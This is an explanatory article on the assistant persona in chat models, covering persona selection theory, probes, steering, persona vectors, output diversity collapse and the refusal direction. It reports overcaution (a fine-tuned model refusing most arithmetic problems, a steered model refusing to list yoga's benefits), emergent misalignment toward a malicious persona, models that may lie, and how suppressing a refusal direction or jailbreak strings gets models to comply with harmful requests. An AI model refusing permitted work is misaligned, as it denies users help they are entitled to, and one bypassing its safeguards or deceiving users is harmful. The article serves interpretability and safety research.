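# Internal representations of the assistant persona in activation space

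## How a language model comes to speak as an assistant

The assistant persona is the helpful, polite, well-informed AI character that a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude adopts when nobody has given it another role. The same model can write as a pirate or a grieving widow if asked. Researchers have found patterns in the internal activity of these models that accompany the assistant and its traits, and they can change a model's behaviour by changing those patterns. It is less clear what the patterns reveal about the model that training produces, which depends on how developers make a chat model and what happens inside it as it writes.

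### From predicting text to answering questions

A large language model begins as a predictor of text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers train the model on books, code, news and web forums. They call this phase pre-training and its product a base model.

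People wrote most of a language model's training text, and much of it is about people, so predicting it well requires some account of who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A base model of Claude continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. That continuation depends on David wanting the job and Linda not knowing that he does. Researchers call a modelled speaker of this kind a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, provided that the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

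A base model has no default speaker. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model of the same size, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

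Developers can get a model that continues text to behave partly like an assistant without further training, by giving it a script of a conversation between a user and an assistant and letting it write the assistant's lines. Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, makes the assistant role permanent. Lambert describes three main components. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of questions with good answers, using the same next-token objective as pretraining, and establishes the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises the probability of whole responses that people (or a model of their preferences) rate more highly. The third component is a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems.

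### Simulators and the persona selection model

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* that people were confusing a base model with the characters it produces. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but are not what the exam tests. The model is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and the characters are the simulacra it generates. A predictor can simulate agents with any goals, including opposed ones in the same scene, without having those goals.

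Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to dialogue. On their account, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, instead of choosing one to play, and each new line narrows the distribution. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chat model that has agreed to think of an object gives answers consistent with one another and finally names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. They conclude that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down", though they were writing mainly about base models and took no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters internally.

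Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, extend this picture to post-trained models. In the formal version of the persona selection model, pre-training produces a probability distribution over personas, and so many hypotheses about the assistant in a dialogue, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example, an input with a response, is evidence that raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the response and lowers the weight of the others.

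Suppose, using invented numbers, that the distribution gives 98 percent to a well-meaning assistant and 2 percent to a malicious one, and that the well-meaning assistant would slip a security hole into a user's code 1 percent of the time and the malicious one 50 percent of the time. After a single example of such code, the weights are 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100, so the probability of the malicious assistant rises from 2 percent to about 50 percent. Marks and colleagues use this reweighting to explain emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can produce bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. It also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant would then write it too and the example is no longer evidence of malice. They think the strict version of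 the idea, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses, goes further than the evidence supports.

In this theory, post-training leaves a distribution over personas, which the conversation narrows further, so the assistant need not be one coherent persona across contexts. A prompt filled with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can therefore lead a model to comply with the next one.

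Some behaviour fits badly with the idea that a language model simulates a person. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it does not, and then corrected itself. Near-gibberish strings found by automated search can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the model is simulating the assistant but lacks the ability to do it well, or has a bug that the input exploits. That may be right, but the same explanation could fit almost any strange output, so these cases are only a weak test of the theory.

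They are also unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant persona explains, and they compare several rival pictures:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask.
- On the operating-system view the network is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that selects which persona will speak, and the selection can serve an end that no persona has.
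- On the actor view another human-like persona is playing the assistant, and may or may not play it faithfully.
- On the narrative view the model simulates a whole story, whose plot may take the assistant somewhere the character never intended.

The router bears most directly on whether a chat model has one character. A model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a well-informed persona who lies. Or it might switch, for that subject only, to an honest persona whose knowledge ends in 2020. A user would see the same denial in both cases.

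Evidence is mixed on whether the assistant's influence extends beyond its own turns. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, without dialogue markers, it continued the text as a data file instead of responding as the assistant. In another test, a user's message promised a pleasant probability problem if a coin came up heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails, and the model had to complete the user's sentence about the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The bias toward heads held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model stayed near even odds, so post-training had also changed how the model wrote the user's lines. The experiment cannot establish whether the cause is a preference of the network, a trait leaking from the assistant into other speakers, or a tendency to predict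 stories that go the assistant's way.

The growing scale of post-training is another reason to doubt the theory, which is most plausible if post-training mainly draws out what the model learned in pre-training. Lambert notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used only about 5 percent of its compute for post-training, but that this share is growing quickly at the leading laboratories. Lambert expects post-training to mainly draw out existing abilities only when it is lighter.

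### One token's path through the network

To look for a character inside a model, researchers need a place to look. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use the text "Michael Jordan plays", and the last of its three words can serve as the token to follow. A lookup table first turns "plays" into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3 70B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron, which processes the vector at one position alone. Both add their output to the vector:

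vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

This running sum is the residual stream. At the position of "Jordan", attention has brought in "Michael", and the perceptrons have combined the two names and retrieved the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. In a later layer, attention carries that fact to the position of "plays" and adds it to the stream there. After the last layer, a final table converts the vector into probabilities for the next token, and "basketball" has one of the highest. The numbers the network computes along the way, such as the vector at "plays" after layer 40, are its activations.

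Much of the research is based on the idea that properties correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose politeness increases along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the activation at some token is h = (2, 1).

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Because v has length 1, this is also the projection of h onto v, or how far h extends along the politeness direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Here it is 2.0 / 2.24, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine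 near 0, so even a modest value can be informative.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection from 2.0 to 5.0. If v controls politeness as supposed, the reply becomes more polite. Subtracting the projection instead gives h − 2v = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero, so the property is removed. A persona vector is a direction of this kind that represents a character trait.

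A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, they collect activations from polite and rude texts and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive for the polite ones. With w = v and b = −1, the activation above scores 1.0 and counts as polite. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes for emotion work as well on base models as on chat models. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model, because the encoding of emotion was there before assistant training.

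A sparse autoencoder learns many directions, called features, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. It rebuilds each activation from the few features that are active, so it might split the vector at "plays" into "Michael Jordan", "basketball" and "present-tense verb". Autoencoders trained on a base model usually transfer well to the chat model made from it. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the chat model, many of them related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. They caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much the chat model inherits.

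### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers built a rich catalogue of what activations contain between 2016 and 2019, and urges care in drawing conclusions from it. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those too.

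Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations and observing the effect on its behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truth. They instructed the chat model Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and split its activations at layer 20 into sparse features. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between the two answers responded to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked in the top 100 only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.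 On statements held back from the ranking, the gap narrowed, but removing shared features still flipped more answers than removing probe-only features, 12 percent compared with 8.5 percent.

An intervention can show that a direction affects a model's output even when researchers are wrong about what the direction represents. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times, without making the model more accurate. The features controlled a bias towards the word "True" rather than honesty.

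Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, swapping middle-layer activations for others changed the answer, although probes found little there. A probe could easily read the count from certain final-layer activations, yet swapping those left the answer unchanged. In steering experiments, a large push along a direction may produce a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, so the evidence is stronger when removing the direction also weakens the behaviour.

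These tools let researchers investigate whether a model has an internal representation of the character it plays, a question Shanahan and colleagues left open. Suppose they find a stable representation of the assistant, and altering it changes much of the model's behaviour. The representation might belong to a single persistent character, formed in training, that organises what the model does across contexts, an outcome called consolidation. It might instead be a switch that selects the model's usual manner of reply, with the model no more committed to a character than it was to an object in the game of twenty questions. Ordinary conversations could look the same either way.

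## A settled character versus uniform answers

A chat model that answers every user in the same friendly tone may have a settled character. It may also have learned a set of stock phrases, or become unable to give most of the other replies it once could. Telling these apart requires stricter definitions than people use in everyday talk about a model's "personality".

### What the terms mean

Consolidation requires training to have left the model with one persistent character that helps determine what it does, whether it is debugging code, comforting a user or turning down a request. The definition does not limit how much the model's responses can vary, just as being honest does not limit an adviser to one way of breaking bad news.

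Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a model's outputs, whatever its internal cause. A mode here is one distinct kind of reply to a prompt. To measure variety, researchers sample many replies, sort them into kinds and often compute an effective number of kinds:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of replies that are of kind i. Four equally common kinds give N = 4. If one kind takes 97 percent and three others take 1 percent each, N is about 1.2, because the rare kinds hardly count. Mode collapse has occurred when N ends up well below its value before training. A value below that of human replies shows a narrow range, though not by itself a loss.

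A templated refusal is a stock refusal that the model gives when a request has a certain feature, without drawing on any wider character. The feature might be a dangerous topic, or only a phrase that often appeared with dangerous topics in the training data.

### Three models with the same answer

Suppose a tester sends three models 100 requests for help with deceiving someone, such as writing fake customer testimonials or forging a job reference. All three reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" every time. Each model's effective number of replies is 1, so no measure of variety can distinguish them.

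Suppose three models decline a request with the same sentence. Model A learned to produce that sentence when a request contains certain phrases. Model B could once respond to such requests in many ways, including by complying, but reinforcement learning moved nearly all the probability onto this refusal. Its responses have also narrowed on other subjects, but separately on each, so its most likely replies have no common source. Model C represents an honest character and declines because that character would decline.

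New prompts and internal changes would pull the models apart:

| Test | Model A: stock refusals | Model B: narrowed sampling | Model C: honest character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for help filming testimonials from real customers | Refuses, because the wording matches | Helps, in its one usual way | Helps |
| Ask for a report on work in which the model made a mistake | Unpredictable, since there is nothing to refuse | Gives its usual report, which may or may not mention the mistake | Mentions the mistake |
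| Ask for five different replies to one of the original requests | Five refusals | A mixture, including some help with the deception | Five ways of declining |
| Suppress the internal trigger for refusing | Helps with the deception, and nothing else changes | Helps with the deception, and stays as narrow on other subjects | May help with the deception, but still admits mistakes |
| Weaken the internal representation of honesty | Little change | Little change | Deceives more often in many kinds of task |

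Real models could combine all three mechanisms, and a single row would be weak evidence, since model A might mention its mistake by chance. The last row is the most informative because only model C's refusals and admissions share an internal cause.

Another useful test is to tell the model to stop role-playing. *Open Character Training* (2025), which describes a method for training a chosen character into a model, used instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" and then had a classifier guess the character from the reply. The model often reverted to a generic helpful assistant when its character came from a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), but less so when the character had been trained in. The test therefore distinguishes a superficial role from a changed default, but not a changed default from a deeply trained style, because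 a classifier can recognise a character by its turns of phrase.

### How uniform the outputs have become

The most detailed account of where variety disappears comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage of post-training. The prompts came from 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics and summaries to stories and contested moral questions. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured variety of wording, variety of meaning, how much the replies contradicted one another, and the effective number of dissimilar replies.

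Two lines of chat models, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. The Think models, trained on reasoning written by only two other models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety of meaning in supervised fine-tuning. The later stages made little net difference, and they ended at 38 percent of the base level. The Instruct models, trained on broader data, lost 38 percent of the base level in supervised fine-tuning, 23 percent in preference tuning and 5 percent in reinforcement learning, which left 34 percent. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 percent, but they solved only 50 to 61 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct.

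On average, the effective number of dissimilar replies fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, though wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Part of the lost variety consisted of errors. A model that used to get a sum wrong in several ways and now gets it right has become more uniform without acquiring a character. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct replies, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one coding test, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and 83 percent on a test of following instructions about format.

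On contested questions, the variety of meaning in the Think model's replies fell by 78 percent, but its replies to the same question still tended to contradict one another. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence. A settled character would more naturally express one view in many different words.

Similarity scores also need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", and reported that metaphors about time from 25 models fell into just two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, and many rarer images also appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Among pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20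 to 32 percent still passed the original study's similarity threshold, so a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The river also appeared in metaphors from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, which makes it weak evidence about the character of any one of them.

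Advice is closer to what people mean by character. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to personal problems on Reddit into five approaches. The three constructive ones are the Healer, who comforts, the Stoic, who challenges, and the Technician, who gives practical help. The other two, the Enabler and the Doomer, are failed versions of comfort and challenge respectively. Across 1,280 situations, three leading models of late 2025 took the Healer's approach in 91 to nearly 100 percent of replies, compared with 46 percent for people. The effective number of approaches, a measure of variety, was between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people.

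On a separate set of 1,652 situations, the Instruct version of Olmo 3 scored 2.33, compared with 4.08 for human replies. The share of Healer replies rose from 27 percent in the base model to 74 percent in the Instruct version. This rise appeared with all three judge models, but a decline in the overall variety of approaches during training appeared with only one.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the Instruct model's activations distinguished the situations quite well, even though its replies were nearly uniform. A probe on the activations, taken before the model wrote anything, picked the fitting approach among the three constructive ones with 65.4 percent accuracy, averaged over the three. The model's replies matched the fitting approach only 30.8 percent of the time. When a challenge was called for, the probe identified it in 75 percent of cases, and the model replied with one in 5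 percent. A probe on the input embeddings alone reached 59.9 percent, so much of this information is in surface features of the prompt, and it's possible that the model doesn't use it.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether models lose variety even when told to play different people. They wrote 1,144 profiles covering 26 attributes, from age and country to hobbies, and had eight models play each one in a personality questionnaire, a set of 131 moral scenarios and a self-introduction. They compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real people, measuring coverage (how much of the human range the simulated people reached), uniformity (how evenly they spread out) and complexity (the number of independent ways they differed). Seven of the eight models scored between 4.6 and 7.3 for complexity, against 14.4 for real people, and their simulated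 people clustered more tightly. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3 but covered only 6 percent of the human range, so its simulated people were varied but mostly unlike real ones.

How much a model's answers narrowed depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer to 84 percent of the personality items but used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, with the best coverage on personality and the narrowest range on the moral scenarios. If one settled character were showing through every role, its influence should be easier to recognise across tasks. Both this paper and the advice study call their finding "persona collapse", but they measure variety in replies, so their main results concern mode collapse.

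### How training narrows outputs without a character

Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model on a few replies through arithmetic alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that picks one outcome at a time and adjusts its probabilities to raise its average reward. For any two outcomes i and j, the logarithm of their probability ratio changes at the rate

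d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1 and outcome 3 earns 0, and the learner currently picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so outcomes 1 and 2 each have an advantage of 0.2. The rate for that pair is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. Outcome 1 pulls away from outcome 2 although it is no better, and its growing probability then enlarges its next update.

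If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the equation would predict no drift, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse unavoidable. Developers also commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the base model's odds between two replies by exp(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Replies with equal rewards keep their original odds, but a small gap can still become decisive. If the odds start even, a gap of 0.1 with β = 50 makes the favoured reply about 148 times as likely as the other. A slight majority among the people who rate replies can therefore produce a model that almost always sides with it.

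Dierking and colleagues, writing in October 2026, distinguished two losses that earlier studies had mostly treated as one: default collapse, in which a model expresses one perspective when nobody asks for a particular one, and steerability loss, in which it can no longer express another perspective on request. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism, with a separate run for each side. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. As training went on, they also lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to.

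The researchers asked whether the models failed to recognise which answer fitted the requested view, or recognised it and gave the other one. Most failures were of the first kind. When the researchers retrained the final Llama models only to recognise which answer belonged to which view, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the one-sided default largely stayed. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may have carried over from one to the other.

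A character that held to its values would likely understand the opposing answer but decline to give it, which is a "won't" failure. These models mostly seem to have lost the ability to identify the opposing answer. However, the default also spread to untrained topics, which suggests that training changed something more general than a list of stock answers.

### Refusals and the refusal direction

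Uniform refusals alone don't show that a model has a settled character. Refusing to help with something harmful looks like an expression of values, but a model can also refuse by following a template. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training request for help with a fake testimonial video. The model should learn to refuse because the testimonials are fake, but it may also learn to associate refusal with "create a video" or "Can you help me".

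Researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Afterwards it refused 96 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, up from none. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the wording of the harmful ones, it refused only 1 percent. It is implausible that a character would object to arithmetic and then stop objecting because of 248 examples about other things.

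A stock opening can have a similar effect even without assistant training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model whose reply begins with an apology goes on to refuse both safe and unsafe requests, including a request to stop a Python process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that formulaic openings in safety training data can make models more sensitive to superficial cues, even when the openings contain no explicit refusal.

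*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found one direction in each model that strongly affected refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, a model with the direction added replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous.

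*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. When a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, stops the model from refusing, the model may still represent the request as harmful.

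Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, covering dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were close to right angles. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals in much the same way, for both harmless and harmful requests. The direction affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Sparse features formed a shared core with more specialised features around it. Removing the safety direction mostly stopped safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of incomplete or unsupported requests.

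The refusal direction is too narrow to be a character. An assistant's honesty and consideration would affect how it reports errors, gives feedback and handles a user's secret, and none of these experiments found that the refusal direction affects such things. A refusal also needs little judgement. In the yoga example, a push along this one direction produced both the refusal and a reason for it. The separation between harmfulness and refusal also supports this, because a model can stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful. But these results aren't evidence against a character either, because Model C in the example would also need some mechanism to turn its character's judgement into a refusal, and that mechanism might well be a single direction.

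### An internal criterion

If neither uniform replies nor a refusal switch will do, the evidence for consolidation has to meet a stricter standard. Four conditions make up a reasonable one:

- A probe or similar method can read the character from the activations, apart from topic and style.
- The representation stays stable across contexts.
- The representation is causally central, so that changing it changes many otherwise unrelated behaviours.
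- Researchers measure all of this without using the variety of the model's outputs.

No published work appears to state this whole criterion, which combines ideas from several. Beckmann and Butlin come closest. They count a region of activation space as a persona if the model tends to settle there and is hard to move away, and if being there gives the model a broad and coherent set of behaviours across unrelated contexts. They distinguish such personas from shallower roles, such as Charles Darwin, that a model can play without taking on a stable profile. The requirement to set aside output variety draws on the work on default collapse and the dispute over similarity scores.

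The condition about topic and style guards against a common error. A probe for honesty may detect only length or medical content, because the honest replies in its training set were longer or more often about medicine. It should work equally well on blunt and polite replies, and on code as well as medicine. Causal centrality needs a similar safeguard, because a large enough disturbance will change every behaviour by making the text incoherent. The changes should form a coherent pattern. For example, weakening an honest character should make the model hide more mistakes and flatter more, without affecting its arithmetic.

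Researchers can still measure behaviour, such as how often a model admits a mistake, but the sameness of its replies is not evidence of a settled character.

### The argument and its main objection

The case for the criterion runs as follows:

1. Consolidation is a claim about what organises a model's behaviour. Variety of output is a separate quantity, which may be high or low in a model with a settled character.
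2. Models with different internal organisation can behave alike on a given set of prompts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to play historical figures. The models answered questions about their identity in character 98 percent of the time, yet probes for truth found little change in how they represented the figures' outdated beliefs. Other training that also changed behaviour moved those representations much further.
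3. A model computes every token from its activations, so a character that organises what it writes must act through them. If the character persists, some trace of it should recur in different contexts, and if it organises behaviour, altering that trace should alter many behaviours.
4. A test that counted uniformity as evidence would give credit to models A and B, which have no character. The measurements must therefore be independent of variety.

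A representation that meets all four conditions is therefore good evidence of consolidation, while uniform answers alone are not. The third premise is the weakest because a character might be spread across the network in a form that no current method can isolate. Failing to find a representation would not show that the character is absent.

A critic can reply that behavioural tests would suffice if the prompts were varied enough. Three of the five tests in the table used only prompts. The results on historical figures also support the critic. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged the models on outdated claims, the fine-tuned ones stood by only 14 percent of them, which exposed much of the shallowness that the identity questions had missed. Some philosophers would go further. Interpretationists, whose view Beckmann and Butlin discuss, think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing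 them predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view, if describing a model as "an honest assistant" predicted everything it did, there would be no further fact about its character for a probe to find.

The disagreement is partly about what a settled character is. A model could have thousands of unconnected habits that together imitate an honest assistant perfectly. An interpretationist could say that this model has an honest character. Under the definition of consolidation it does not, because no single character organises the habits. Representationalists, who also look for internal states that function as beliefs and desires, would examine the mechanism before deciding.

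Nobody can say when the prompts are varied enough, either. If contexts differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, and 100 prompts would cover about one in ten thousand. Testing would probably miss a model that switches to another persona for one rare combination. Internal measurements also rely on a finite set of prompts and could miss the same switch, but they let researchers make riskier predictions. If one representation underlies both model C's refusals and its admissions of error, weakening it should also change how the model reviews a friend's bad novel, a behavior nobody had thought to test.

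## Finding a character trait as a direction in activation space

To weaken a model's honesty by changing its activations and see what else changes, researchers need to know which activation pattern corresponds to honesty. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a method for finding such a pattern, called a persona vector, from a short description of the trait. Many others have since adopted the method.

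### From a description to a vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used the method to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They went through six steps:

1. They described the trait, as responses that put other people's good first, often at a cost to the speaker, without expecting anything back.
2. They prepared contrasting instructions, five that called for altruistic responses and five that called for the opposite.
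3. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Both sets of instructions used the same questions.
4. They collected responses to all 500 combinations of instruction and question, and a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each one for altruism from 0 to 100. They kept a pair only if the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.
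5. They ran Qwen over each remaining response and averaged the residual stream over the response's tokens, which gives one vector per response at each layer.
6. They subtracted the average vector of the non-altruistic responses from the average vector of the altruistic ones.

The formula, at any one layer, is

v = (1/n₊) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ hⱼ⁻

where hᵢ⁺ is the averaged activation of one response that shows the trait, hⱼ⁻ is that of one response that does not, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of responses on each side.

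Both groups answer the same questions so that the subtraction cancels what their responses have in common. If the altruistic responses were about charity and the others were about salaries, the difference would partly represent the topic. The scoring matters because models do not always follow the instruction, and a selfish response in the altruistic group would shift that group's average toward selfishness.

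Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation had only three entries. Two altruistic responses have the activations (4, 1, 5) and (2, 3, 3), which average to (3, 2, 4). Two selfish responses have (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 3), which average to (1, 1, 2). The persona vector is then

v = (3, 2, 4) − (1, 1, 2) = (2, 1, 2)

and its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

A new response has the activation h = (1, 3, 2). Its projection onto v is the dot product of h and v divided by the length of v, or (1 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 3 = 3.0. The average altruistic response projects to 5.3 and the average selfish one to 2.3, so the new response is closer to the selfish average.

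Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation becomes (3, 4, 4) and its projection rises to 6.0, a little above the altruistic average. With α = 2, the activation becomes (5, 5, 6) and its projection rises to 9.0, higher than that of either altruistic example. Strong steering often garbles a model's text, probably because it pushes activations into regions they never normally occupy.

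Other researchers use variations of much the same method. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes vectors for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, built from five pairs of instructions and 400 responses. *Persona Matters* (2026) adds a minimum coherence score to keep garbled text out of the averages. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps where the default assistant sits among other characters, includes vectors for 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic". The choice of helper model seems to matter little, since *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for Llama 3 8B still worked well when small open models wrote the contrasting instructions.

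### What a trait vector measures and changes

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector in economic games. In the dictator game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. Instructions that encouraged altruism raised both the altruism scores and the projections onto the vector, so the projection can be used to measure altruism. Steering with the vector also changed the model's decisions. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with a coefficient of 3.

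Lambert describes taking the projection onto a trait's direction at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict how strongly the response will show the trait.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. A coefficient of −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but its offers rose again with stronger negative steering. Selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism. Lambert reports a cosine similarity of −0.84 between the *PERSONA* vectors for being outgoing and being solitary, so even opposite traits don't have exactly opposite vectors.

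Steering can also change what a model says about a trait without changing its decisions to match. When Sun and Zhang steered the model toward forgiveness, it used more forgiving language, and the judge scored it higher. Yet it became less generous in a game where the other player had already betrayed its trust, often sending about $30 and describing this as a careful step toward rebuilding confidence. Most studies of persona vectors score only the response text, so by their measure this steering would be a success.

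A trait's vector may encode more than the trait it is named for. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested adding a trait's vector while fine-tuning a model on data that would teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to fit the data, and the model should show less of the trait once the vector is removed.

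Applying a vector for hallucination (making up facts) changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests in one benchmark that got a harmful answer fell from 61 to 22 percent, while the hallucination score stayed at about 95 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the fine-tuning data had probably weakened refusal already, so the vector may partly have undone that damage. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when looking for causally central traits, because a vector that mixes several properties can change several behaviours even if no single trait underlies them.

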